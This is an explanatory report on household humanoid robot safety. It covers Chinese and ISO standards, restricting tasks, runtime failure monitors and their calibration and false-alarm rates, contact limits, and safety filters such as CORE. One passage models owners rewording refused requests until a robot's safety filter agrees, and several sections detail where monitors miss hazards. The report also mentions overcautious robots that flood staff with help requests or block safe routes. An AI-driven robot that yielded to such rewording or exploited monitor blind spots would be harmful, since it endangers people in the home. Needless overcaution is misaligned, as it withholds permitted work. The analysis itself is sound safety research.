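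Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that a humanoid should grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time, and soft or fragile ones at least 85% of the time. It also reports a recommended speed limit near people. The simulation standard gives every company the same scenes and rules so that buyers can compare results.

These standards should make manufacturers' claims easier to compare, but they mostly concern whether a robot can do its job. An 85% success rate allows 15 failures in every 100 attempts to pick up something fragile, and it doesn't distinguish between leaving a glass on the table and smashing it. Like any list, the common set of simulated scenes leaves out situations that a robot may encounter.

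Further Chinese rules may deal with safety more directly. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that on 2 December the industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoids, along with eight other mandatory standards, including ones on electrical and mechanical safety. The public can comment on the plans from 3 to 9 December. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) describes an earlier draft guideline that called for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028. The guideline's requirements for industrial humanoids concern "structured and semi-structured" industrial environments, so its drafters also start with a limited kind of place.

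### What critics want from a household standard

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 does not address the hardest part of its subject. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that a home robot and the people around it keep changing each other's behaviour. If a robot approaches an elderly woman in a narrow hallway, she may step back, and the robot must then respond. Safety therefore depends on both of them, and testing the robot alone cannot establish it.

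Lee accepts that ISO 13482 and its related guidance recognise hazards such as unpredictable movement and wrong decisions by the robot, but objects that there are no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise from how people and robots interact. Lee also asks whose way of walking the committee will treat as normal, and says that older adults, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the working groups.

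The criticism about criteria is fair. ISO does have test methods for personal care robots, but a manufacturer that picks its own tests from its own list of hazards can leave out the woman in the hallway. Lee's remedy would be hard to put into practice. Engineers would ask which states the robot engages with, including the states of the people around it, and whether it stays safe across their full range. Showing that it does would require describing the full range of human behaviour in a home, which is the same coverage problem. A committee could more easily require manufacturers to include certain people in their tests, such as people who use walking frames, and that would be an improvement.

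Prather and Keller's report comes from the IEEE Humanoid Study Group, which does preparatory work for standards committees. The group found that existing robot standards are mostly written for machines that stay upright when the power goes off. It asks for tests of stability, guidance on how humanoids should interact with people, and a shared classification of all robots. It suggests that ASTM develop test methods, IEEE performance measures, and ISO safety thresholds.

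The group's sample classification grades robots separately on their physical capabilities, their behaviour, and the tasks and environments they are meant for. On mobility, for example, a robot fixed to the floor scores 0, one that stays upright without power scores 1, and one that can climb or hold a handrail scores 4. A regulator could use such grades to write restrictions, such as barring from nurseries any robot that needs power to stay upright, though the group doesn't propose this itself.

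It also compares risks across settings. It rates most warehouse risks as manageable if companies apply existing standards, though crowded aisles and handing things to people need more guidance. For general-purpose home assistants, it lists the top risks as privacy and cybersecurity, overreliance, and the robot's limited abilities in cluttered rooms. For robots that care for elderly or disabled people, it ranks physical safety first. The ranking for home assistants seems to understate physical risk, because the same report says a falling humanoid could trap a toddler or a pet, and its list of household risks omits semantic hazards.

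### The case for restriction and the objections

Vermeer and colleagues make the most general case for restriction. They want designers to favour specialised robots, start with as little capability as the job needs, and justify each addition. They mainly worry that an attacker might take over large numbers of robots, but they also apply the principle to malfunctions. It works just as well for honest mistakes, since a robot vacuum cleaner that misunderstands an instruction still cannot mix bleach with ammonia.

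Restriction also has the best record of any response to the coverage problem. Every driverless taxi service depends on it, and California's freeway order against Waymo worked without a software fix. Limiting a household robot to familiar chores keeps it to work where tests in other homes are most informative.

One drawback of these restrictions is that they make the robot less useful. According to Lee, a robot that is safe only in standardised rooms with healthy adults is "not really a domestic humanoid at all". Vermeer and colleagues concede that there are few ways, if any, to restrict capable robots without giving up economic benefits. Humanoids are also a poor choice for a single job, because a machine built for that job will usually be faster and cheaper. Few people would pay $20,000, the price of 1X's NEO, for a robot that only does laundry.

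Lee's objection is convincing against limits on rooms and people, but much less so against limits on tasks. A robot that did the washing safely in ordinary homes, among children, pets and clutter, would be worth having, just as a dishwasher is. A humanoid's price makes it hard to justify restricting it to one chore, but one that did ten well-tested chores would still be far easier to assess than one that accepts any request. The manufacturer could also add chores as evidence accumulates.

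A more practical worry is that owners will ignore the limits. In the earlier invented example, 10 million requests led to about 101 serious injuries, 100 of them from the 1% of requests for untested types. A filter that blocks 90% of the untested requests would reduce the total to about 11 injuries while refusing only 0.9% of all requests.

Filters also refuse some permitted requests. If this one refuses 2% of them, owners will see 198,000 wrong refusals and only 90,000 right ones. When more than two thirds of refusals are mistakes, people will learn to reword their requests until the robot agrees. If they get half of the correctly blocked requests through this way, injuries rise from 11 to 56. The filter still prevents nearly half of the injuries, far less than a test of the filter alone would suggest.

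The best reply is to rely on limits that persuasion cannot change, such as an arm too weak to lift a heavy pan. If the robot needs a stronger arm, the manufacturer should test the filter with real owners who want the job done, because rewording a refused request is foreseeable misuse. Restrictions are easier to enforce in workplaces, where employers can train staff and discipline those who ignore the rules. Vermeer and colleagues add that manufacturers might design robots that comply with the letter of a restriction but not its purpose, and regulators may struggle to inspect large numbers of robots.

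The most serious objection is that limiting a robot to one task does not limit the conditions it can meet in a home. A robot that only moves laundry from a basket to a machine still shares the floor with a crawling baby, and somebody can leave a glass on top of the basket. Restricting the robot's tasks does not remove the people who live in the house, and even if it worked only when they were out, it could still encounter a cat.

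This is true, but a restriction can be useful without closing the domain completely. The laundry robot has a few dozen actions, and for each one testers can ask what might be underneath, on top, inside or in the way. They will miss some of the answers, but far fewer than they would for a robot that also cooks, cleans and looks after children. For the baby, the glass and whatever else the testers miss, the manufacturer needs a robot that can notice when something is wrong while it is working.

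## Detecting unfamiliar situations during operation

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a robot while it works and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. Developers hope that monitors will catch dangers their scenario tests missed. A monitor needs some measurable sign of danger, not a list of every dangerous situation, but the signs in common use are indirect.

### Four conditions that can trigger an alarm

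A monitor may look for input unlike the training data, for a departure from the permitted domain, for an action that is about to fail, or for a hazard. Any of these can occur without the others.

| Condition | A case where only this condition occurs |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | The robot meets a mug of a new shape, carries it safely and puts it down |
| Departure from the permitted domain | A robot that may work only downstairs folds towels in an upstairs bedroom like hundreds in its training data |
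| Action about to fail | A familiar sock is slipping out of the gripper and will land on the carpet |
| Hazard | The robot hands somebody a familiar glass that is hot enough to burn them |

A safety case depends mainly on the hazards, and the other conditions are imperfect clues to them. A monitor that detects only unfamiliar input would flag the mug but not the hot glass. Tsai and colleagues' lamp cord is an intermediate case, because the lamp, cord and pitcher are all familiar and only their connection is new.

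Leaving the domain is the easiest condition to detect when simple sensors can measure the domain's limit. But if the limit involves hazards such as toddlers or hot oil, the monitor has to recognise them.

Most published experiments measure how well a monitor detects task failure. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, counts reliability as evidence of safety only when a study ties it to reducing hazards. Even high detection rates are therefore only indirect evidence about injuries. The survey also calls the use of uncertainty to trigger an intervention "immature".

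### How the monitors work

Each layer of a robot's neural network turns the camera image and instruction into a list of numbers, often thousands long. These numbers are the network's internal features, and similar situations tend to produce similar features. The simplest monitors compare the robot's current features with those that developers recorded during successful runs. A large distance to the nearest recorded features suggests that the situation is unfamiliar.

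*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that uses two networks to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. A small network with random, fixed settings turns features into arbitrary outputs. The developers train the other network to copy those outputs on successful runs. It copies them well in familiar situations and badly in situations it was not trained on, so the monitor can use the size of the mismatch as its score without searching through stored examples.

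Another approach is to check how much sampled actions differ. Many robot models generate movements partly at random, so a monitor can request several candidate movements for the same camera image. The robot probably has a workable plan if they all reach for a mug's handle, and probably doesn't if they scatter. But the candidates will also be widely separated when a robot could reach round a bottle equally well from the left or the right. FIPER therefore divides the possible hand positions into bins and measures entropy, which is low when the candidates fall into a few bins and high when they spread over many.

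Sampling can make failure detection slow. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that STAC, a method that checks whether successive plans agree where they overlap, needed 1.45 seconds per decision with 256 samples. That can be too slow to prevent an accident, since a glass can fall off a table in less than half a second. A score that Xu and colleagues designed needed at most 0.04 seconds.

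Learned failure predictors need examples of both success and failure. Developers record and label runs of each kind, then train a small network to turn the robot's internal features into a failure score. *SAFE* (2025) describes such a predictor, which adds less than a millisecond per decision. It relies on the finding that features from failing runs tend to cluster together even when the tasks differ, so it might work on tasks it wasn't trained on.

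If a robot carries a plate well for 20 seconds and then drops it, labelling the whole run as a failure teaches a failure predictor that good carrying is a bad sign. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, had people mark when each failure began. They found that a predictor gives better early warnings if it trains only on the part of each run before that moment, so that it learns what comes before a dropped plate rather than what a dropped plate looks like. Their predictor also names the likely kind of failure, such as a bad grasp, which could help the robot choose a correction.

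Finally, a developer can use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, to assess the scene. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) uses one to check the alarms from a simpler monitor. Its system, FIDeL, compares each camera image with recordings of people guiding the robot through the task. When an image differs too much, the vision-language model receives a description of the task, the closest recorded image, the current image and a map of where the two images differ. It classifies the difference as harmless, such as someone walking past in the background, or as a failure, such as a spilled cup.

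Vision-language models contain broad knowledge of household dangers, but they are slow and tend to detect a failure only once it is obvious. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) report that their learned predictor was 13.1% more accurate than a monitor based on a vision-language model and ran more than 2,000 times as fast.

All these methods could miss the hot glass. It looks the same as a cold glass, so the features are familiar. The candidate movements agree, and the handover is going to succeed. A vision-language model might flag the glass as possibly hot if steam were visible or if the model had been given the information that the glass had just come out of an oven. Otherwise the robot needs a temperature sensor.

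### Setting the alarm threshold

Each scoring method needs a threshold above which the alarm sounds. Many recent monitors set it by conformal prediction, which uses a batch of successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) has a simple example:

1. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, here 5% of successful runs.
2. Record 19 successful runs and note the highest score in each.
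3. Set the threshold at the highest of those 19 peaks.

If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions as the 19, its peak is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest and setting off the alarm, which is the 5% the developer chose. This holds for any score, good or bad. With N runs and a tolerable rate of α, the threshold is the peak in position (N + 1)(1 − α), counting from the lowest and rounding up. Ten runs are too few for a 5% guarantee, because the new run has a 1 in 11 chance (9%) of scoring higher than all of them.

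The guaranteed rate is also an average over all the batches of runs a developer might have recorded. A batch that happens to contain only low peaks gives a threshold that is too low. With 19 runs, there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the threshold will cause false alarms in more than a tenth of later successful runs.

Scores often rise and fall during a task, so Xu and colleagues vary the threshold over time. Their monitor, FAIL-Detect, sets the threshold at each moment to the average score of successful runs at that moment, plus a margin calibrated in a similar way.

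None of this limits the number of missed failures. A monitor that produced random numbers could meet the 5% guarantee and still miss 95% of failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only recognizing successes, because they calibrate without examples of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrate on recorded failures. They look for a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the rate of false alarms below a maximum and detects at least a minimum share of failures before they happen.

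The runs used for calibration must also have actually succeeded. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studies runs that a robot's automatic check wrongly records as successful. If such runs enter the calibration batch, their high scores can raise the threshold and make similar failures harder to detect.

The most serious limitation for a household robot is the assumption that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Developers install the monitor because the robot will meet situations unlike those in the calibration batch. If the next run takes place in a different kitchen, its peak is no longer equally likely to have any rank, and the 5% rate is no longer justified.

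Conformal calibration still provides a sound test of familiarity, because a successful run under the calibration conditions has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm. But the calibration doesn't limit how often harmless new situations trigger the alarm or how often dangerous ones go undetected.

Xu and colleagues tested failure detectors on a two-armed robot folding a red towel, then made the task unfamiliar by crumpling the towel and putting a blue spatula beside it. In another task, wiping up a spill, they swapped in a green towel. With thresholds calibrated on the original scenes, most detectors performed worse in the changed ones, and some marked nearly every successful run as a failure. This was partly because the robot moved slowly or jerkily in the changed scenes even when it succeeded, so some of those alarms may have been reasonable.

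Podolinsky and colleagues tested the problem more directly. All the calibrations that their procedure certified met both targets on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, only 40–86% of them met the false-alarm target, depending on the setting. Competing monitors did much worse, at 0–21%, but a guarantee that may fail more than half the time is still of little use in a safety case.

Xu and colleagues got better results by recalibrating with successful runs from the changed scene. For a household robot, that could mean collecting 19 successful runs of each task in each new home before relying on the alarm. This might be practical for a robot that only does laundry, but not for one that accepts any request.

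### Detection rates, false alarms and warning time

Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that cause no alarm. Guessing scores 50%. The best version of FAIL-Detect in each setting averaged about 76% across four simulated tasks and about 74% across two tasks on real robots. A monitor that scored 75% and made both kinds of error at the same rate would miss a quarter of failures and raise a false alarm in a quarter of successful runs.

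Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two tasks with real robots (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They changed some scenes, for example by altering the size of the blocks. They also tried different ways of combining the monitor's two scores, which measure how unfamiliar the features are and how scattered the actions are. The table gives averages over the five tasks. Alarm time is when the monitor flagged a failing run, as a share of the longest run allowed.

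| Alarm sounds when | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Average plus margin | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both scores are high | Set separately for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score is high | Average plus margin | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
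| Either score is high | Set separately for each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

FIPER normally raises an alarm only when both scores are high, and its preferred version detected 91% of failures. Raising an alarm when either score is high can detect every failure, but it also stops almost every successful run. Römer and colleagues suggest using either score when failures could endanger people, which would be sensible for a robot carrying boiling water. But people would not keep using a household robot for long if it stopped during most of its successful tasks.

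The rows also show how much false-alarm rates can differ from the chosen target. Römer and colleagues averaged these rates over targets from 1% to 10%. With both scores required, the conformal guarantee applies to the "average plus margin" and "constant" thresholds, yet false alarms occurred in 16% and 13% of successful runs, respectively. The changed scenes probably explain much of the excess. The researchers also trained and calibrated the monitor on the same runs, which the guarantee does not strictly allow.

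FIDeL's results show that many anomalies are harmless. Rolland and colleagues recorded ten tasks, including setting a table and pouring coffee, and also tested a soldering robot. Their novelty monitor did much worse when they counted only real failures as correct detections, because it often flagged harmless things like stray screws on the bench. When a vision-language model checked the monitor's alarms, the combined system flagged 85.8% of the moments that showed a failure and did not flag 74.8% of the others. The check dismissed a few real failures.

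*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports the best detection figures. In one test, its monitor detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs, but half the alarms came at least 10 steps after the failure began. On a physical robot, false alarms rose to 13%, and the monitor scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 84% of the time. The uncertainty range for that last figure is wide, from 64% to 100%, because the robot failed so few times.

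The paper attributes the difference to how long recording continued after a failure. In simulation, failing robots carried on until time ran out, so about 65% of each failed run's recording showed the aftermath. On the physical robot, an operator stepped in, leaving only about two seconds of aftermath. A monitor that does well in simulation may therefore be good at recognising a robot that has been stuck for some time, which is little help in preventing an imminent failure, such as dropping a knife.

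The scoring in many studies encourages late alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a failure as detected if the monitor raises an alarm at any point in the run, even after the failure has happened. Podolinsky and colleagues count only alarms raised no later than the failure, and they improved early detection on unseen tasks by up to 30% over the best competing predictor. A late alarm can still prevent further damage, but Tsai and colleagues warn that a robot that detects a danger too late may have no safe action left.

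### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that one task in 1,000 involves a hazardous new situation, and that a monitor detects 90% of these and gives a false alarm in 5% of all other tasks. These figures are invented, but they are more favourable to the monitor than most of the experimental results. In 10,000 tasks:

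- 10 tasks are hazardous, and the monitor detects 9 of them and misses 1.
- 9,990 tasks are not hazardous, and about 500 of them cause false alarms.
- The monitor raises about 509 alarms, of which 9 (1.8%) are real.

At 20 tasks a day, an owner would get roughly one false alarm a day and one real alarm every eight weeks. Most people would soon start dismissing the alarms without looking. Sinha and colleagues similarly warn that an overcautious robot could overwhelm remote staff with requests for help.

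The share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Detecting all 10 hazards would raise that share only from 1.8% to 2.0%. The table keeps detection at 90% and varies the false-alarm rate, starting with the 35% from FIPER's preferred version.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 tasks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3,497 | 0.3% |
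| 5% | 500 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% |

Test sets hide this problem because they contain so many failures. For its physical experiments, *SAFE* collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks. On a test set like that, 95% of the invented monitor's alarms would be real. The monitor would be no worse in a home, but only 1.8% of its alarms were real there because hazards are far rarer.

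A slower, more careful check of each alarm, as in FIDeL, can filter out false alarms. If the check dismissed 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones, the owner would see about 58 alarms in 10,000 tasks, 8 of them real. Missed hazards would rise from 1 to about 2.

A monitor that overlooks a cord in one image will probably overlook it in the next, so checking the same scene repeatedly adds less protection than independent checks would. If a monitor missed a hazard 10% of the time and its errors were independent, three checks in a row would miss only one hazard in 1,000. Correlated errors would make that figure higher. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) notes that programs that judge whether a robot has finished a step may also make highly correlated errors from one moment to the next in the real world.

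The monitor in the example would still be worth having. It would reduce the number of hazardous situations the robot continued through from 10 to one, provided the robot could respond safely to every alarm. But at one missed hazard per 10,000 tasks, a fleet of 10,000 robots that each did 20 tasks a day would miss 20 hazards a day, and the developer would still need to know how many of those led to injuries.

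### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the internet?

Novelty detection requires a definition of what is familiar. For a robot trained only on 500 recordings of one kitchen, the recordings provide that definition. A general-purpose robot also relies on a model that was earlier trained on internet data, which the robot's developer often cannot inspect. Sinha and colleagues ask what it would mean for something to be "out-of-distribution (OOD) for the internet", that is, unlike anything in such data.

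Hardly any household object would qualify as unfamiliar, because the internet has plenty of pictures of lamps, cords and glass pitchers, and probably some of cords caught on things. But an object can be familiar to the part of the model that recognises things and still be entirely new to the part that controls the arm. A model trained on pictures of caught cords, for example, has not necessarily learned how to move a lamp whose cord is caught.

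Most monitors define an unfamiliar situation as one that differs from the robot's own successful runs. FIPER used 50 such runs for each simulated task and 10 for each physical one. This definition is clear, but it makes almost everything a general-purpose robot does unfamiliar. *SAFE* objects that such robots will often meet new tasks and that a monitor should not treat every new task as a failure.

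Park and colleagues tested five novelty detectors on OpenVLA doing simulated household tasks, and their results support the objection. On tasks the detectors had seen, balanced accuracy ranged from 53% to 76%. On unseen tasks, four of the five scored between 49% and 55%, roughly the same as guessing, and the best scored 64%.

Choosing what to compare a new situation against is difficult in much the same way as choosing task types when estimating missing mass. If the comparison set is as broad as the internet, nothing is new, and if it is as narrow as ten runs of one task, everything is. A useful comparison would identify differences that affect whether the robot can do the task safely. Sinha and colleagues call this task relevance and list it as an unsolved problem. Evidence from outside robotics suggests the problem is hard. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*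 (2026), a study of data affected by COVID-19, found that standard tests detected a change in every prediction task but could not distinguish harmless changes from those that ruined the predictions.

Sinha and colleagues also doubt that uncertainty alone can reveal every dangerous situation. A robot that has cleaned many times with bleach and many times with ammonia could mix the two without hesitation, and its features and movements might look normal.

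### The monitor's own coverage problem

Developers also have to test the monitor, and they measure its detection rate on a set of known failures. If they report that it detects 90% of hazardous new situations, they must have tested it on a sample of them, but the situations that matter most are those nobody thought of. The argument about scenario tests therefore applies to the monitor as well. Sinha and colleagues similarly say that safeguards for a generalist robot may themselves need to be "safety generalists".

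Many monitors also share the robot's blind spots. *SAFE* and FIPER use features from inside the robot's own model, so if the model doesn't represent the cord around the pitcher's handle, the monitor can't detect it. Xu and colleagues noticed that their scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. FIDeL is less likely to share the robot's blind spots because it processes the images with a separate network.

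One reply is that monitoring may be easier than acting. To move the lamp, a robot has to choose a long series of precise movements, whereas a monitor only has to detect that something is wrong and issue a single warning, without working out how to free the cord.

*SAFE* provides some of the best evidence for this, though it does not make the argument. It cites evaluations in which robot models succeeded at 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of unseen ones. One version of its predictor gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 81% of the time on familiar tasks and 78% of the time on unseen ones. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the predictor's performance fell much less than the robots' did. Methods that measured distance or novelty lost between 6 and 13 points.

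The unseen tasks in those tests came from the same simulators as the familiar ones. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the predictor on a real robot under much larger changes, including new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. With the robot model π0, *SAFE*'s predictor scored 0.41, while a rule that always predicted failure scored 0.73. With another model, π0-FAST, the predictor scored 0.75 and the rule 0.77. More than half the runs failed, which favours the rule, but a useful monitor should still outperform it.

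Rajaprakash and colleagues then added altered scenes and reworded instructions to the predictor's training and calibration data. Its scores rose to 0.54 for π0, still below the simple rule's score, and 0.81 for π0-FAST. Monitoring thus seems easier than acting when the changes are moderate, but not always when they are large. A monitor also needs varied training, for much the same reason that a robot does.

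The reply is more convincing for hazards that people have already described in writing. A vision-language model can identify putting metal in a microwave as dangerous even if no robot has ever practised it. Tsai and colleagues describe experiments in which a semantic safety filter turned this kind of knowledge into limits on movement. The filter stopped a robot arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove, and it restricted the arm's movements more when the arm carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge. A monitor like this could recognise thousands of dangerous combinations that its developer never tested, provided it correctly identified the objects and how they were connected. Misunderstanding the scene was one cause of CORE's failures.

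A developer can partly test whether a monitor detects unforeseen hazards by having one group build it and another group, working separately, invent hazards for it. The test would then measure how often the monitor detects hazards its builders had not considered. The detection rate would probably be lower for hazards that neither group imagined, which the developer could learn about only from robots in use.

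## Safe behaviour in situations the robot does not recognise

A monitor helps only with the dangers it detects, so developers also want protections that work when it misses one. Motors too weak to break a rib, for example, are too weak in every room and during every task, including tasks nobody tested. Some of these protections need no understanding of the scene, but others need it almost as much as the monitors do.

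### Limits on force, speed and mass

The usual contact limits for robots come from ISO/TS 15066, which ISO (2016) wrote for industrial robots working close to people and later absorbed into ISO 10218. ISO/TS 15066 treats two kinds of contact separately (definitions reproduced by Certifico). In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps part of a person's body against something else, such as a hand against a table. In transient contact, the robot bumps into somebody who can recoil.

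The limits are meant to prevent pain as well as injury. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* traces them to a University of Mainz study of 100 people and 29 body regions. The researchers used a small, angular plunger to find the force and pressure at which pain begins, according to *Medical/biomechanical requirements* from DGUV, Germany's accident insurers.

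Inmotion's industry guide *Cobot Safety* gives a limit of 140 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 14 kg, for clamping force on the chest, and about twice that for a brief bump.

China's new humanoid standards recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily. That is about half an adult's strolling pace. At that speed, a moving mass of 30 kg has a kinetic energy of ½ × 30 × 0.5², or 3.75 joules (J), the same as a 1 kg bag of sugar after falling 38 cm. The standards also require humanoids to be able to reach 1 m/s. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the same mass would have 15 J at 1 m/s.

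A slow-moving robot can still exceed the force limits. Suppose a person has their back to a wall and their chest compresses like a spring, by 1 mm for every 25 N. If the chest absorbs all 3.75 J, the peak force is √(2 × 25,000 × 3.75), or about 430 N, which exceeds both limits for the chest. Padding or motors that give way on contact would reduce the force. A manufacturer therefore has to measure forces as well as restrict speed.

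Neither limit covers a fall. A 65 kg humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor releases about 570 J if it collapses (65 × 9.81 × 0.9), roughly 150 times the energy of the slow-moving 30 kg mass. If it toppled like a rigid pole 1.63 m tall, its head would hit the floor at nearly 7 m/s. This energy comes from the robot's height and weight, so walking slowly does not reduce it.

Prather and Keller's report describes safe contact limits for humanoids as completely unknown. Researchers worked out the existing limits for single arms on stable bases, and for people who had chosen to work with them. The report suggests soft contact points, a low centre of gravity and airbags. It also sketches a rule that would make a humanoid stand almost motionless whenever someone was close enough for it to fall on them. For a robot 1.63 m tall, that rule would stop most work in a narrow kitchen whenever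 someone walked in.

ISO's draft report *Safety of machinery* (2025) would extend contact limits to machinery in general. It proposes limits on force, pressure and energy, including for foreseeable misuse, but only for the body up to the shoulders, so it would not help with a toddler whose head is level with the robot's gripper. ISO has not published the report and has sent the draft back to the committee.

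### Harm that needs very little force

In 2016, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked a safety conference whether a force-limited robot would still be acceptable if its job involved handling a knife, Control Design reports. A force of 5 N, about the weight of half a litre of water, is far below the limit for the chest. It is barely noticeable when spread over 10 square centimetres of a blunt gripper, but on a knife tip of 0.1 square millimetres the pressure is 10,000 times as high.

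The limits also do not cover hot drinks. A 250 ml mug of tea at 80°C gives up about 45,000 J of heat as it cools to body temperature, so it can scald someone however little energy the arm uses to tip it over. A robot that leaves a stove on may not be touching anything when the fire starts.

A robot also needs enough strength to be useful, which limits how weak designers can make it. China's standards recommend that humanoids be able to move loads of 15 kg or more, according to Beijing Daily. A 15 kg box that slips from 1 m lands on the floor or someone's foot with nearly 150 J of energy.

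Developers can limit some of these hazards by changing the equipment instead of the robot. A cup with a tight lid spills very little when knocked over, and a hob with a timer switches itself off. These measures don't require the robot to recognise anything, but somebody has to think of each one.

### Safety filters and backup controllers

A safety filter checks each movement command before it reaches the motors, and changes the command if it would take the robot out of a defined set of safe states. Many filters use a control barrier function, whose value is positive inside the safe set and zero at its boundary. For a robot moving around a building, this value can be the distance to the nearest forbidden area.

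The filter limits how fast the robot's distance to the boundary may shrink. CORE, for example, allows it to shrink by a quarter of its current value per second, so the robot can approach at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 2 m away and 0.1 m/s when it is 0.4 m away. If the planner's command would exceed this limit, the filter substitutes the closest command that obeys it. The permitted speed falls to zero at the boundary, so the robot never crosses it, provided that the boundary is in the right place and the robot moves as commanded.

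A backup controller is a simpler, trusted program that takes over when the main one is about to do something dangerous. Before each action, a monitor calculates whether the backup could still bring the robot to safety afterwards, and if it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. If the backup can bring the robot to safety at the start, and the robot never takes an action that would change this, the backup will always be able to do so.

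The calculation depends on a model of the robot and whatever it is carrying. Suppose the backup brakes at 1 m/s² and the robot is moving at 0.5 m/s. The robot needs 12.5 cm to stop, so the monitor allows another step only if at least that much clear space will remain. If the robot is carrying a full cup that spills when braking exceeds 0.5 m/s², it needs 25 cm. A monitor that still uses the model for an empty cup will switch to the backup 12.5 cm too late, and the robot will either spill the contents or collide with something.

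Neither method requires a list of tasks. A filter that keeps a robot's arm away from people's faces works equally well during dusting and cooking. But engineers still have to specify which states are safe, which is the hard part for semantic hazards.

### Inferring the rules from what the robot sees

CORE tries to work out the safe states during operation. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, describe how it does so:

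- A vision-language model looks at the camera image and writes rules in a fixed format, such as "unsafe: around the wet-floor sign" or "unsafe: between the cones".
- A second model finds the sign or the cones in the image. The system then uses depth measurements to mark safe and unsafe areas on a floor map with 20 cm squares.
- A control barrier function keeps the robot out of the unsafe squares.

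The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential street. In half of the 60 runs, the robot's planner tried to take it somewhere it shouldn't go, such as through a line of cones. In the other half, the planned route was safe and CORE was supposed to leave it alone. They compared CORE with three other filters: one that only avoided obstacles, one whose rules a language model had written before the run, and one that received the correct rules in advance.

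| Filter | Success on safe routes | Success on unsafe routes |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | 100% | 0% |
| Rules written before the run | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 100% | 96.6% |

The obstacle filter stopped none of the unsafe runs, because a robot can pass between two cones without touching either. The rules written in advance were too generic to help much. These results are direct evidence that developers struggle to write the right rules beforehand and that a robot can sometimes infer them while operating.

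CORE succeeded in 26 of the 30 trials on a real four-legged robot. One failure came from an overcautious rule that blocked a safe route, and the other three came from objects the system misidentified or rules it applied to the wrong area. Enforcement did not fail in these trials or in the simulations.

Enforcement was unusually easy in these experiments because the robot only had to move across a floor, and Ravichandran and colleagues treat standing still as always satisfying the filter. Their model of the robot includes only its position, heading and speed, not its balance or any load it carries. A robot arm holding a pan of hot oil may have no action that always satisfies the filter, so enforcement could fail more often there.

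Reading the scene also takes time. On a set of 100 images, the vision-language model identified the unsafe areas correctly 85% of the time and took 4.1 seconds on average. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers about 2 m in that time. In two of the simulated failures, the model recognised the danger too late.

Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that CORE will keep at least 90% of journeys out of unsafe areas if their estimate of how reliably it detects those areas is right. That would still allow up to one journey in ten to enter an unsafe area. They based the estimate on those 100 images, which came from their own test environments, so it may not hold elsewhere, just as an alarm threshold calibrated in one kitchen may not work in another.

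### When stopping does harm

Most industrial arms are safe once they stop and the brakes hold, but a two-legged robot can still fall over with its joints locked, as Prather and Keller's report points out. The report grades possible responses to an emergency stop or power failure. The lowest grade is cutting the power, followed by applying the brakes, curling up to become smaller, and looking at the surroundings and moving to a safe position. At the highest grade, the robot always holds itself so that it would miss anyone nearby if it collapsed.

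A load can make stopping dangerous even for an arm that cannot fall. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment from *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026). A robot arm carried an open cylinder of water, 8 cm across, along a curving path and made an emergency stop near its top speed of about 0.49 m/s, which is just inside China's recommended speed limit near people.

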